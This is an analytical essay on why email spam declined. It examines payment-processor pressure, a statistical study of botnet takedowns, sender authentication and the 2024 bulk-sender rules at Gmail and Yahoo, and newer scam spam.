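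Shops have kept looking for ways around test purchases. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a summary of a 2016 talk, describes payment companies that specialise in rejecting test purchases while letting real orders through. In 2012, individual programmes had done this themselves and lost considerable sales as a result. A specialist that serves many shops can compare buyers across them and might annoy fewer customers, though the summary gives no figures.

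Private enforcement can also harm legitimate sites. The EFF, an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, objects that payment companies have cut off websites with information about sexuality, medicines or whistleblowing, and that the owners had no clear way to appeal. A brand owner's complaint takes effect quickly because no judge has to examine it, but the lack of judicial review also makes mistakes more likely and harder to correct.

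### The missing link to email

McCoy and colleagues measured merchant accounts and programmes, but not how much email spammers sent for each programme before and after a complaint, so their study can't show how much the closures reduced spam. Many of the programmes also attracted customers through search results and hacked websites, so a programme could have lost sales from those sources without any change in the email sent for it.

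The campaign worked best against software sellers, where it could reduce spam volume the least. Software made up only 2% of the 2010 spam for the goods that Levchenko and colleagues studied, so that spam would have fallen by just 2% if every spammer who advertised software had stopped and sent nothing in its place. Pharmacies, which accounted for 93% of it, mostly kept selling.

The timing also rules out complaints as the cause of the steepest part of the decline. In Symantec's figures, that part was over by March 2011. Visa's new rules came into force three months later, and the fines began in November. Banks may have contributed to that decline in other ways. DnB Nord closed nearly all its accounts for spam-advertised shops in February 2011, and SpamIt's owners had been saying that card payments were unreliable when they decided to close. But there is no estimate of how much spam the closures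 or the payment problems prevented.

Payment pressure more plausibly explains why spam stayed low after 2011. By October 2012, according to Savage, processing fees for new pharmacy accounts had roughly doubled and two of the programmes in the study had more or less shut down. If fees rose from 10% to 20% of sales, a programme with a profit margin of 10 to 20% would have been left with 0 to 10%. Savage expected the surviving programmes to cut spammers' commissions, which were then 40 to 50%. A cut from 40% to 30% would reduce a spammer's income per message by a quarter across all mailboxes, not just those with better filters. Mailings would have become unprofitable first for spammers who rented their botnets at a fixed price.

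## A statistical test of twelve takedowns

Measuring a takedown's effect requires an estimate of how much spam there would have been without it, which before-and-after counts don't provide. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate this by fitting a single statistical model to ten years of spam data. They then measured how far spam differed from the model's predictions after twelve takedowns, including McColo, SpamIt and Rustock. They found that few had a lasting benefit and concluded that other measures had probably caused most of the decline in spam.

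### Counting the computers that send spam

The data came from one spam trap, a whole internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. Between January 2005 and December 2014, it collected more than 127 billion messages from over 440 million internet addresses. The researchers matched senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. These providers covered over 80% of the main broadband markets in those countries.

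For each provider and week, they divided the average number of addresses that sent spam each day by the number of customers. They called the result "wickedness", though "sender rate" describes it better. The rate for all providers together ranged from 0.00091% to 0.33%, or from about one sender per 110,000 customers to one per 300.

The sender rate differs from spam volume because a computer that sends ten messages counts as much as one that sends ten thousand. Edwards and colleagues also ran the analysis with messages per customer and report essentially identical results, though they don't show them. The rate falls when providers gain customers, even if the number of infected computers stays the same. That hardly matters over six weeks, but it could account for part of the decline over ten years.

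Spam from one provider in Pakistan rose 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. But in most weeks, a provider's spam was close to the previous week's level, and the model relies on this.

### Predicting each week from the week before

In simplified form, the model for one provider is

ln *W*(this week) = *a* × ln *W*(last week) + other factors + *b* + error

where *W* is the sender rate and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns percentage changes into amounts that can be added. The number *a* determines how much of last week's level carries over. For 2005 to 2010 it was 0.994, so the model predicts that each week will be almost the same as the last. The other factors, such as national income per head and how well connected the provider is, have small effects. The error term allows for extreme values, so that a few spikes like the Pakistani one don't distort the results.

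Each takedown has its own term *b* for the week it happened and for each of the next six weeks. If a takedown makes no difference, its *b*s should be close to zero. The researchers counted any *b* that was not statistically significant as zero.

Each *b* converts to a percentage change of *e*^*b* − 1, and the sum of the *b*s gives the cumulative change. After McColo, for example, *b* was −0.19 in the first week, a fall of 17.4%. McColo's *b*s add up to +0.37, a rise of 44.6%. The later weeks must have added 0.56, so the sender rate climbed about 75% from its first-week level.

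The model accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but it uses last week's level as an input, and predicting "the same as last week" works well for anything that usually changes slowly. Without that input, the figure drops to 58%. Neither figure is much evidence for or against the takedown estimates.

### The twelve results

Each date below is the first one in the weekly data after the takedown, and the methods follow the study's classification. "Cut off" means defenders broke the connection between infected computers and their command servers.

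| Takedown | Date | Method | First week | Over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | 11 November 2008 | Cut off | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | 24 December 2009 | Servers taken over remotely | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | 5 March 2010 | Cut off | not significant | −3.5% |
| SpamIt | 1 October 2010 | Closed by its owners | not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab and SpamIt | 29 October 2010 | Servers seized, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
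| Rustock | 19 March 2011 | Servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood and Rustock | 16 April 2011 | Cut off | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | 17 September 2011 | Cut off | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant | 1 April 2012 | Cut off | not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | 24 June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum and Hermes-Carberp | 22 July 2012 | Cut off | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | 22 January 2013 | Cut off | −21.7% | +113.8% |

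Six of the twelve takedowns reduced the sender rate in the first week, but after four of those six, the rate ended up higher than before. The study classes all four as cases where defenders cut off the servers. Only Bredolab, Rustock and Waledac were followed by a decrease over six weeks.

Both of the larger lasting decreases followed physical seizures, which Edwards and colleagues note without claiming that seizure was the cause. Of the seven takedowns they class as cut off, one was followed by a lower rate. With just two seizures, a split this favourable to seizure would arise by chance about one time in twelve. The classification is also debatable, because American authorities seized five of Coreflood's command servers. If Coreflood counts as a seizure, the chance rises to more than one in five.

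Three rows name two events because the second came less than six weeks after the first, and the model could not separate their effects. This makes Rustock's decrease less certain than it looks. Coreflood's takedown came four weeks after Rustock's, so the −13.9% probably covers only those four weeks, and the next row includes the rest of Rustock's effect. If so, the combined change is 0.861 × 1.138 = 0.98, and by late May 2011 the sender rate would have been only 2% below its level before the Rustock seizure.

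The same calculation for SpamIt and Bredolab gives 1.061 × 0.828 = 0.88, a decrease of 12% by 10 December 2010. On this reading, the largest decrease in the table followed the loss of a major paymaster, a botnet seizure and an arrest.

### The turning points of December 2010 and June 2012

Edwards and colleagues also looked for dates when spam began to behave differently. They divided the decade into periods, gave each its own version of the equation, and searched for the dividing dates that fitted the data best. The best pair was December 2010 and June 2012. A model with two dividing dates fitted significantly better than models with one or none, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The researchers lacked the computing power to test for more than two.

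These dates are when the equation changed, not necessarily when spam started to fall. The researchers describe the steep decline in their graph as starting in mid-2010. Among the changes in December 2010, national income became about three times as important in predicting a provider's sender rate.

The paper suggests that better real-time filtering may explain the first turning point. It cites evidence that filters had forced spammers into more expensive methods, such as hacking large numbers of email accounts, and that even legitimate bulk mail had trouble getting through in early 2011. But Google had been using such filters since 2006, so the explanation also needs a reason for the delay, such as the gradual spread of strong filters to more mailboxes.

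Other causes fit the date at least as well. A graph from M86, published by KrebsOnSecurity, shows spam falling sharply from October to the end of December 2010, after SpamIt closed. Rustock also stopped sending spam on Christmas Day. Edwards and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that credits both better filtering and the takedowns of Cutwail and Rustock. But their twelve takedowns don't include Cutwail's in August 2010, so any effect it had would appear in the model as part of the baseline.

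The researchers suggest that payment pressure caused the June 2012 turning point. Visa had tightened its rules a year earlier, spammers were complaining about card processing, and Symantec reported a large drop in pharmacy spam for 2012. The timing is plausible because Visa's fines had begun about seven months before the turning point, and programmes would have needed time to run out of banks. However, the Hermes-Carberp arrest and the Grum takedown also happened that summer.

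The trap may also have begun to miss more spam. Its trend resembled that of Spamhaus until mid-2012, after which Spamhaus recorded a brief rise in spam while the trap recorded a further decline. Edwards and colleagues think that spammers had changed their tactics in ways the trap didn't detect. If so, the second turning point might partly reflect spammers who stopped mailing the trap but kept mailing other addresses.

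The researchers found little lasting effect from takedowns, so they concluded by elimination that other measures "were likely the main driver of the decline in overall spam volumes". Their model includes no measure of filtering or payment pressure, so it cannot test whether either reduced spam. They list filtering as something to add in future work.

The study is also hard to use as evidence for payment pressure. It counts the closure of SpamIt, the clearest case of spammers losing their income, as one of the takedowns, and its model shows no decrease until Bredolab's servers were seized four weeks later. Anyone who accepts the table as proof that takedowns failed should also accept that SpamIt's closure had no measurable effect by itself.

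### Where other records disagree

The result for McColo is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Google saw spam volume fall by 70%, not 17%, and volume did not recover fully until late March 2009. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) reports that the increase began two weeks after the disconnection. On Google's figures, volume after six weeks would have been a little over half its old level, whereas Edwards and colleagues put the sender rate at that point 45% above its old level.

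Both could be right if spammers had replaced their lost botnets with more computers that each sent less. DiBenedetto and colleagues found that the number of addresses identified as spam sources kept growing after McColo, and Google suspected that the new botnets sent less mail. But then the researchers should have found a different result for McColo when they analyzed messages per customer, and they report that doing so made essentially no difference.

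A more likely explanation is that the model appears to count every provider equally, whatever its size. Suppose one large provider has 900 infected computers and four small ones have 25 each. A takedown stops 600 computers from sending spam at the large provider and none at the others. The total falls by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, but the average per provider, calculated with logarithms as in the model, falls by only 20%. If the spammers then infect a few dozen new computers at each small provider, the average can rise above its original level while the total stays far below 1,000. The model would then be a reasonable guide to what happened at a typical provider, but not to how much spam the world received.

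The trap may also have received an unusual mix of spam, which the researchers warn might reflect "only a few unsophisticated spam gangs". This could explain why they found no significant change in the week after SpamIt closed, when security companies saw total spam fall by 20 to 40%.

Not all of the disagreements make takedowns look worse. After Bredolab, Kaspersky Lab saw spam drop by a third, then return to its mid-October level about ten days later, but Edwards and colleagues found a decrease that lasted six weeks. For Rustock, they found a 20.2% drop in spam in the first week, which is between Kaspersky's estimate of about 15% and Symantec's of 33.6%.

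In early 2011, Kaspersky found that spam had already returned to its level of the previous September. It forecast a full recovery to the summer 2010 level by May unless the police acted again. Microsoft seized Rustock's servers in March, and spam stayed low in Symantec's figures. One company's forecast is a weak substitute for a statistical model, but it suggests that the seizure stopped the recovery.

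The study agrees better with other evidence about early 2010. Landesman (2010), a researcher at the security company ScanSafe, reviewed the actions that winter against Lethic, Waledac, Mariposa and Zeus and found that four companies' figures showed steady or rising spam. MessageLabs measured spam at 89.4% of email in February and 90.7% in March, or about 16% more spam for every wanted message. The Register (2010) quoted Google's explanation that when one botnet goes offline, spammers "simply buy, rent, or deploy another". Lethic itself survived a shutdown by an internet company in January 2010 and was active enough later that year for Symantec to notice when it went quiet on 28 December.

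### How much one spam trap can establish

Edwards and colleagues anticipated some objections to their data. Earlier research had found that part of it, from 2006 and 2009, matched industry reports on the amount of spam and the countries it came from. The small decline in spam the trap caught in 2013 also matched figures from Symantec and Kaspersky. The researchers estimated the turning points from the data rather than picking dates that suited a theory. They also tried several more complex models, but none predicted better.

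A study of another kind of crime shows why a second data source would still matter. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) applies a similar method to police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target with traffic. It uses several separate counts of attacks. For an intervention around Christmas 2021, one count showed a significant effect, while another showed a slight rise that was not significant. A study with only one of these counts could have reached either conclusion, depending on which count it used.

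That analysis also adjusts for the season and the long-term trend. Edwards and colleagues' equation has no seasonal term, although spam clearly varied by season. Kaspersky reported that spam fell in the first ten days of January 2011 because many infected computers were switched off for the holidays. The six weeks for Mariposa began on Christmas Eve, so they included a holiday and the return to work.

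Some of the botnets were also poor tests of whether takedowns reduce spam. Criminals used Coreflood and Carberp mainly to steal banking details. Mariposa's operators briefly regained control of their botnet and used it to attack internet providers, which the researchers mention as a possible reason for the increase after that takedown. The date for Kelihos seems to be wrong. Court papers date Microsoft's action to 26 September 2011, nine days after the date in the table. Unless the table's date is a misprint, the first-week figure describes a week when Kelihos was still working normally.

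The increases are the strongest reason not to treat the percentages as the effects of takedowns. It is hard to believe that losing Virut made the world's sender rate more than double, even though cutting off a botnet might provoke its operators into infecting more computers. Multiplied together, the twelve six-week figures give an almost tenfold increase between 2008 and 2013, when spam was falling. The *b*s probably also reflect whatever else was happening in those weeks, such as another botnet's expansion. The researchers acknowledge that their model can identify correlations but not causes.

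This problem affects the decreases as well. The table is therefore better evidence that spam often recovered within weeks of a takedown than of how much any particular takedown raised or lowered it.

### What the six-week limit means

Under the model, a decrease still present after six weeks would fade slowly, although the summary of the six-week finding in *Marked for Disruption* could be read to mean that any benefit disappears by then. Each *b* measures a further change in one particular week, and Edwards and colleagues stopped at the sixth week because they found no significant changes after it. At the 2011 value of *a*, 0.991, about half of any decrease present at that point would remain a year and a half later.

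Six weeks is therefore a less arbitrary choice than it seems, but it excludes benefits that build up over successive takedowns. Landesman agreed that the actions of early 2010 had done little to reduce spam, but still thought they were worthwhile because they set legal precedents and made hosts and domain registrars bear some of the costs. Her example was Troyak, a network that carried 48.5% of the Zeus traffic ScanSafe saw. Other providers repeatedly disconnected Troyak, but it reconnected each time, at first in less than a day. Landesman presumed that every move cost Troyak money and thought it might also lose legitimate customers.

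Microsoft's Waledac case fits this argument. It had almost no effect on spam in the spring of 2010, but a year later the company went back to court for the much larger action against Rustock. A statistical model that estimates each takedown's effect separately would not attribute any of that later action to Waledac.

### Spam that moved to other countries

The researchers also fitted separate models to regions and countries. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, the sender rate was significantly lower in South America and higher in the rest of the world. After the McColo takedown, the rate rose in nearly every region. Among individual countries, it rose in Romania, Hungary and Russia but fell in Belarus. In the Czech Republic, the rate nearly doubled in the six weeks after the Bredolab seizure, even though it fell worldwide.

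Edwards and colleagues suggest that botnets may migrate. An operator who loses computers in one country has a reason to look for new ones elsewhere, which is a form of displacement. The researchers did not test this idea, and small countries with only a few providers in the data could show large swings by chance.

Kaspersky's records from 2010 provide more direct evidence. Many of Cutwail's infected computers were in the United States. After the takedown in late August, spam sent from the country fell to about a third of its previous level in September, and by November the country was no longer among the top 20 sources. Meanwhile, more spam came from Europe and Brazil. Kaspersky also found that emails carrying malicious programs tended to target a region shortly before it began sending more spam, as one would expect if the operators were recruiting replacements there. Kaspersky believed the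 operators never fully replaced the American computers they had lost, so displacement was only partial.

### Botnet takedowns since 2013

Kelihos, which appears twice in the table, had a backup system that let infected computers pass instructions to each other without a central server. Security companies disrupted a third version in early 2013, but Kelihos was still one of the largest spam botnets in 2015. It ended in 2017, when Spanish police arrested its operator and American authorities took control of the network.

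The main targets since then have been botnets that use email to spread malicious programs. In March 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order against Necurs and predicted which domain names its infected computers would try, so that registries could block them. Police forces from several countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021, but it was back by November. The FBI and its partners took over QakBot in August 2023 and removed it from infected computers, but a new version appeared in small email campaigns that December.

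Emotet returned after ten months and QakBot after less than four, so a six-week study would have missed both comebacks. *Marked for Disruption* warns that operators may rebuild a botnet in a form that is harder to take down if the takedown is incomplete or they escape prosecution. Operation Endgame, a series of European-led police actions that began in May 2024, tries to prevent this by targeting several botnets of this kind at once, along with their operators.

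Total spam is a poor measure of these newer operations, because a botnet that spreads ransomware can do great damage with relatively few messages. The available figures show little sign of a large effect on spam. The share of email that Kaspersky classed as spam fell by 2.28 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which means about 9% less spam for each wanted message. Even if Endgame caused the whole drop, it was small compared with the fall of 2010 and 2011.

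## Requiring senders to prove who they are: the Gmail and Yahoo rules of 2024

Sender authentication works at the receiving end, unlike takedowns, which acted on the machines that sent spam. Its basic techniques date from the mid-2000s, but Gmail and Yahoo only began requiring the full set from bulk senders in February 2024.

### Two messages, three checks

Every email has two sender addresses. Readers see the From address, and mail servers report failed deliveries to a separate return address. The original design of email lets a sender write anything in either.

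Suppose a bank emails a customer from alerts@examplebank.com, and a fraudster sends the same customer a fake notice with the same From address. The fraudster uses his own server and a return address at a domain he owns.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending machine. The bank publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. The list is in the domain name system, the public directory that translates domain names into network addresses. The customer's mail server takes the domain from the return address, looks up that domain's list and checks whether the connecting machine's address is on it. *How is E-mail Sender Authentication Used and Misused?*, by Mori, Takahashi and colleagues, prints the 2011 record of ietf.org, the domain of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets email standards. The record lists six ranges of addresses and ends with "-all",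 meaning that receivers should reject mail from any other address. The bank's notice passes SPF, but so does the fake one, because the fraudster has listed his own server in the record for his own domain.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature, which the bank's server computes from the message with a secret key. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the domain name system and uses it to check whether the bank signed the message and whether anyone has changed the signed parts. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes signing as a way to "claim some responsibility for a message". The fraudster doesn't have the bank's key, but he can sign for his own domain and pass this check as well.

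*Forward Pass* (2023) notes that neither SPF nor DKIM verifies the From address, the only address the customer sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the From address, a match called alignment.

| Check | Bank's notice | Fake notice |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Pass, for examplebank.com | Pass, for the fraudster's domain |
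| DKIM | Pass, for examplebank.com | Pass, for the fraudster's domain |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail, because neither domain matches examplebank.com |

The fraudster could put the bank's domain in the return address too, but then SPF would fail because the bank's list doesn't include his server.

The bank also publishes a policy that tells receivers how to handle messages that fail DMARC. The three options, summarised in *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), are to do nothing, treat the message as spam, or reject it. Receivers do not have to follow the policy, and for years many didn't. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) sent forged messages to accounts at different providers. Depending on the forged address, 56 to 100% reached the inbox at providers that checked nothing, 43 to 77% at those that checked only SPF and DKIM, and 3 to 61% at those that also checked DMARC.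 Almost every provider that checked DMARC refused messages forged to appear to come from facebook.com, which had a policy of rejection.

Genuine mail can also fail these checks. If the customer forwards mail from an old university address, SPF fails because the university's server is not on the bank's list. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer to each message may break it. A company that asks receivers to reject mail that fails therefore risks losing some of its own mail.

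### What a pass is worth

The IETF published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026 and put it on the track to become a full internet standard (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026). That version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), explains that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised its use, not that the message is safe or wanted. DMARC also does nothing about lookalike domains, such as examp1ebank.com, or about a sender who types "Example Bank" as his display name and uses an unrelated address.

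Authentication is useful because it lets the receiver keep a record of how a domain behaves. Without it, a fraudster's forgeries would count against the bank they imitate, so the bank's record would be a poor guide to its own mail. Herr and Levine advise that messages that fail authentication should not affect a domain's reputation.

Gmail was already scoring senders in 2006. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Google used its own classifier and the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to count the spam and wanted mail from each source, then turned the counts into a score. It immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. In an earlier paper, *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, Taylor (2006) describes how Google scored the domains that passed SPF or DomainKeys, the forerunner of DKIM. Buchheit (2007) quotes the paper's main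 result, that spammers' domains clustered around zero and most other domains scored between 90 and 100. Many messages from domains in between came from legitimate bulk senders with poor habits.

Reputation costs a spammer money if he has to keep replacing his domain. In 2010, a domain cost up to $1 when bought in bulk. Going by the Storm figures, a spammer earned a commission of about $3.14 per million messages, so a $1 domain would pay for itself after roughly 320,000 messages. If receivers learned to refuse its mail after 100,000, it would have earned 31 cents. The spammer can't easily solve this by sending everything in the first hour, because receivers distrust sudden bursts. Yahoo's *FAQs* warn that a spike in sending can make a domain look as if someone has broken into it.

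These sums deter only spam that earns very little per message. A fraudster who expects to take hundreds of dollars from one victim can afford a new domain every day. Reputation puts more pressure on shops, newspapers and other businesses that want to keep the same name for years.

### The rules for bulk senders

Google and Yahoo jointly announced their rules in October 2023. Microsoft followed with similar rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services, which it describes in *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*.

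| | Gmail | Yahoo | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 or more messages in 24 hours | "Significant volume", with no published number | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| One-click unsubscribe | Required for marketing mail | Required for marketing mail | Not among the 2025 requirements |
| Complaints | Below 0.3% | High rates can delay mail | Not among the 2025 requirements |
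| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* gives the details for Gmail. Google adds up all the mail from a company's main domain and subdomains, and a domain that reaches the threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must set up both SPF and DKIM, though only one of them has to match the From address. Smaller senders need only one of the two. Marketing messages must include a one-click unsubscribe link, and the sender must act on the request within two days.

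The complaint limit applies to messages that users report as spam. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Google recommends staying below 0.1%, or five complaints. Above that level, a sender's messages are less likely to reach the inbox.

Google may delay or reject messages that fail authentication, or send them to the spam folder. Its stated penalty for too many complaints or a missing unsubscribe link is milder. It stops helping the sender with delivery problems. A sender with too many complaints can get help again after its complaint rate stays below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Losing this help matters to a retailer whose receipts are going missing, but a spammer is unlikely to have asked for it. Complaints hurt a spammer more by damaging his reputation as a sender.

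Google enforced the rules gradually. According to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, bulk senders at first received temporary errors on a small portion of their failing messages, and Google planned to start rejecting such mail in April 2024. The unsubscribe requirement followed that June. In November 2025, Google stepped up enforcement with both temporary and permanent rejections. Microsoft sends failing mail to the junk folder and may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

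All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", under which a domain's owner doesn't ask receivers to block forgeries. Most marketers who rushed to meet the deadline chose this policy, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The receivers' own rules can still block some of these forgeries. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* states that once a domain passes the threshold, every message from it must pass DMARC. A forgery in the name of a large retailer should therefore fail at Outlook.com whatever policy the retailer has published.

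### What happened to unauthenticated mail

Kumaran reported in the October 2023 announcement that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Gmail began requiring some form of authentication from all senders in 2022.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. Valimail, which sells DMARC services and welcomed the results, cited these figures from a Forbes article.

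If the 65% drop and the reduction of 265 billion messages describe the same period, senders would otherwise have sent Gmail about 408 billion unauthenticated messages, and they still sent about 143 billion. If the later fall started from that level, only about 9% of the original amount remained.

The drop of 265 billion messages is much smaller than the amount of spam. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, so even if all the missing messages had been spam, they would amount to about 18 days' worth, or 5% of a year's.

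Many of the unauthenticated messages that disappeared were probably not spam. When a shop starts signing its newsletter, the number of unauthenticated messages falls even though the shop sends as many newsletters as before. The increase in bulk senders following good practice suggests that this happened often. The number also falls when a spammer starts signing his mail.

Reported scams fell 35% over the 2024 holiday season, which is the closest thing to a measure of abuse before and after the rules. Wen credited the fall mainly to new AI models. The rules may have made those models more accurate, since messages are easier to classify when the sender is known, but Google hasn't published anything that would separate the two effects.

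Figures from other companies are no clearer. The share of spam in email that Kaspersky measured fell only slightly in 2025, when Microsoft's rules took effect and Google tightened its own. Cloudflare saw malicious mail rise while spam fell. That could be because bulk advertisers found the rules harder to meet than fraudsters did, but Cloudflare's customers and its ways of classifying mail may also have changed.

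### Whether authentication caused the earlier decline

Compulsory authentication came too late to explain the historical fall in spam. In Symantec's figures, the steepest part of the fall ended in March 2011. DMARC's developers announced it in 2012, and Gmail's general requirement followed in 2022.

Senders began using these checks voluntarily before the 2024 rules. Surveys cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records at between 37% and 54% of the million most popular websites, and the share rose over time. Firstpost's *Google says its getting the better of spam and phishing mails*, which appears to date from late 2013, reports that 89.1% of the mail Gmail received came from servers covered by SPF and that 76.9% carried DKIM signatures. By then, over 80,000 domains had policies that let Google reject hundreds of millions of messages a week. Even 900 million a week would be only about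 1% of the spam that Symantec's totals imply for June 2015, and the steep fall in spam had ended long before 2013.

In 2011, Mori and colleagues took about four million messages that a company network had received in one month and checked them against the SPF records of the senders' domains. A commercial filter had already sorted the messages into spam and wanted mail.

| SPF result | Spam | Wanted mail |
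|---|---|---|
| Pass | 11% | 46% |
| Neutral | 1% | 1% |
| Soft fail (suspicious) | 7% | 7% |
| Fail | 5% | 1% |
| Domain has no SPF record | 75% | 45% |

If the company had rejected everything that failed the SPF check outright, it would have stopped 5% of the spam and lost 1% of its wanted mail. Rejecting soft failures as well would have stopped 12% of the spam and lost 8% of the wanted mail. Spammers could avoid failing the check by using one of the many domains that had no SPF record.

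Requiring a pass would have stopped far more of the spam (89%), but it would also have blocked 54% of the company's wanted mail. Receivers could not impose such a rule until most legitimate senders had set up authentication, so Google had good reason to wait and then enforce its rules in stages.

These percentages may not apply to all spam. The company's server temporarily refused messages from unfamiliar senders, and most botnets don't try again, so the logs leave out much of the botnet spam. But the full mix of spam would have to be very different for SPF failures to be a major cause of the fall.

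Authentication could also have reduced spam indirectly by improving filters. Gmail was using SPF and DomainKeys to score senders by 2006, and Taylor and colleagues observed soon afterwards that spammers were moving to reputable free email services because more receivers checked authentication. This probably raised spammers' costs over several years, but it is a poor explanation for drops in spam of 20 to 40% within days of SpamIt's closure.

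### Blocking direct mail from home connections

Internet providers had already found a simpler way to control who could send. Mail servers receive messages from each other through a numbered channel called port 25. Ordinary home users don't need to contact other companies' mail servers directly, because their own mailbox provider delivers their messages, so many internet providers block home customers' outgoing connections to port 25. An infected computer on a blocked connection can't deliver spam the way Storm's workers did. It has to go through a mail server that normally requires a password and can limit the number of messages.

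Receivers can also apply the same rule. Spamhaus publishes a list of addresses that internet providers assign to home users, and Microsoft warns that it may refuse connections from such addresses. In the 2011 study, about 115,000 of the 142,000 addresses that sent mail to the company were on the Spamhaus list. A receiver could have refused these senders, 81% of the total, without reading a message or knowing whether any of the computers were infected. Servers that apply this rule will also refuse mail from anyone who runs a mail server at home.

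Port blocking is a more plausible contributor to the fall in spam volume than SPF, because a block by the internet provider reduces volume directly, while a refusal by the receiver only stops the message from going further. But providers introduced port blocking one by one over many years, so its effect is hard to separate from other causes, and botnets such as Rustock could still send tens of billions of messages a day in 2010.

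### Spam that passes the checks

The designers of authentication expected spammers to adapt. Wong, who co-authored SPF, listed the likely responses in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*, including publishing SPF records, buying new domains and reusing expired ones.

By 2011, many spammers were publishing SPF records. Mori and colleagues found them for 37% of about 66,000 domains on a Spamhaus blocklist, compared with 58% of the 500 most popular websites. Some spammers' records authorised every address on the internet, so mail from any computer in a botnet would pass the SPF check. Others included the servers of companies such as Google, apparently to look respectable.

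eWeek argued that spammers who authenticate their mail are "playing right into our hands", because receivers can then attach a reputation to their domains. This is correct for a domain that a spammer uses for long enough. A record that authorises the whole internet is also a sign of spam in itself, as Mori and colleagues pointed out.

Spammers can also stay below the threshold for bulk senders by splitting their mail across many domains. Sending 4,000 messages a day from each of 250 domains adds up to a million a day, and Gmail requires only SPF or DKIM from each domain. At Storm's rate of income, however, a $1 domain would take 80 days to pay for itself, so this method makes more sense for fraud than for selling pills.

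Many attackers are better off using someone else's good reputation. Mail from a stolen account passes every check because it comes from the owner's provider. Spammers also used software to open thousands of webmail accounts. Taylor and colleagues found that spammers got around the picture puzzles meant to stop this by having people solve them, either for pay or for access to another website.

Attackers can misuse a provider's reputation without keeping an account there. In a replay attack, the spammer sends one message to himself through a reputable provider, which signs it with DKIM. He then resends exact copies to a million people from other machines. The signature covers the message but not its route, so every copy still passes DKIM and DMARC. Gmail's requirement for both SPF and DKIM doesn't necessarily help, because the spammer can pass SPF with a return address at his own domain while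 the provider's signature still matches the From address.

Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, studied over 800,000 phishing emails and about four billion other messages delivered to thousands of organisations during three months in 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing emails and 30.0% of the clean ones passed DMARC authentication.

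There was roughly one phishing email for every 9,200 clean messages that month. Among messages that passed DMARC, there was about one for every 26,000, and among those that didn't, about one for every 7,200. A pass was therefore mildly reassuring, but the lack of one was almost no evidence of phishing. When the researchers trained a classifier to detect phishing, the authentication results were its least useful inputs.

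The comparison probably understates what authentication achieves, because the data excluded forgeries that receivers had already rejected. Three quarters of the organisations also sent their mail through an outside filtering service, which may have caused genuine messages to fail SPF. The study also predates the 2024 rules, so more clean mail would pass today.

Information about the sending network was more useful, though it also had limits. Over a third of the phishing came from networks that sent almost entirely legitimate mail, most of it from three that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. A receiver can't block those, since they also sent about 60% of the clean mail. Luo and colleagues also identified 132 networks with a high proportion of phishing, but only 26 qualified in more than one of the three months, apparently because the attackers had moved on. A detector that kept updating each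 network's record found 3 to 5% more attacks than the security company's existing classifiers.

The providers' control over their own customers may have worked better. Fewer than 50 of the 800,000 phishing emails came from the published addresses of Gmail or Outlook, even though about eight million messages in the data came from Google's network. Luo and colleagues suggest that large providers cap the number of messages an account can send and prevent forged From addresses. Their labels covered only phishing with links, so the count would miss any scams from these accounts that asked the victim to reply or phone a number.

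## Spam and scams that do not need a card payment

Pressure on acquiring banks hurts only criminals who take card payments. Much of the spam sent in 2025 and 2026 has no shop behind it, and the criminals get money, or passwords they can use to get it, in other ways.

### What spam consists of now

Advertising is still a large part of spam. The security company VIPRE processed 1.8 billion emails in the first quarter of 2026 and classed 46% of the spam as commercial, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *VIPRE report says attackers shift to trusted services* (2026). Drug advertising continues too. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes many offers for Ozempic and questionable substitutes.

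Much of the rest is fraud. Kaspersky found emails that promoted fake investments, told tenants to pay overdue rent into a new account, or invited companies to become suppliers to a famous brand in return for a "refundable" deposit. It blocked more than 80,000 of the supplier emails in December 2025. Kaspersky also counted over 144 million malicious attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before.

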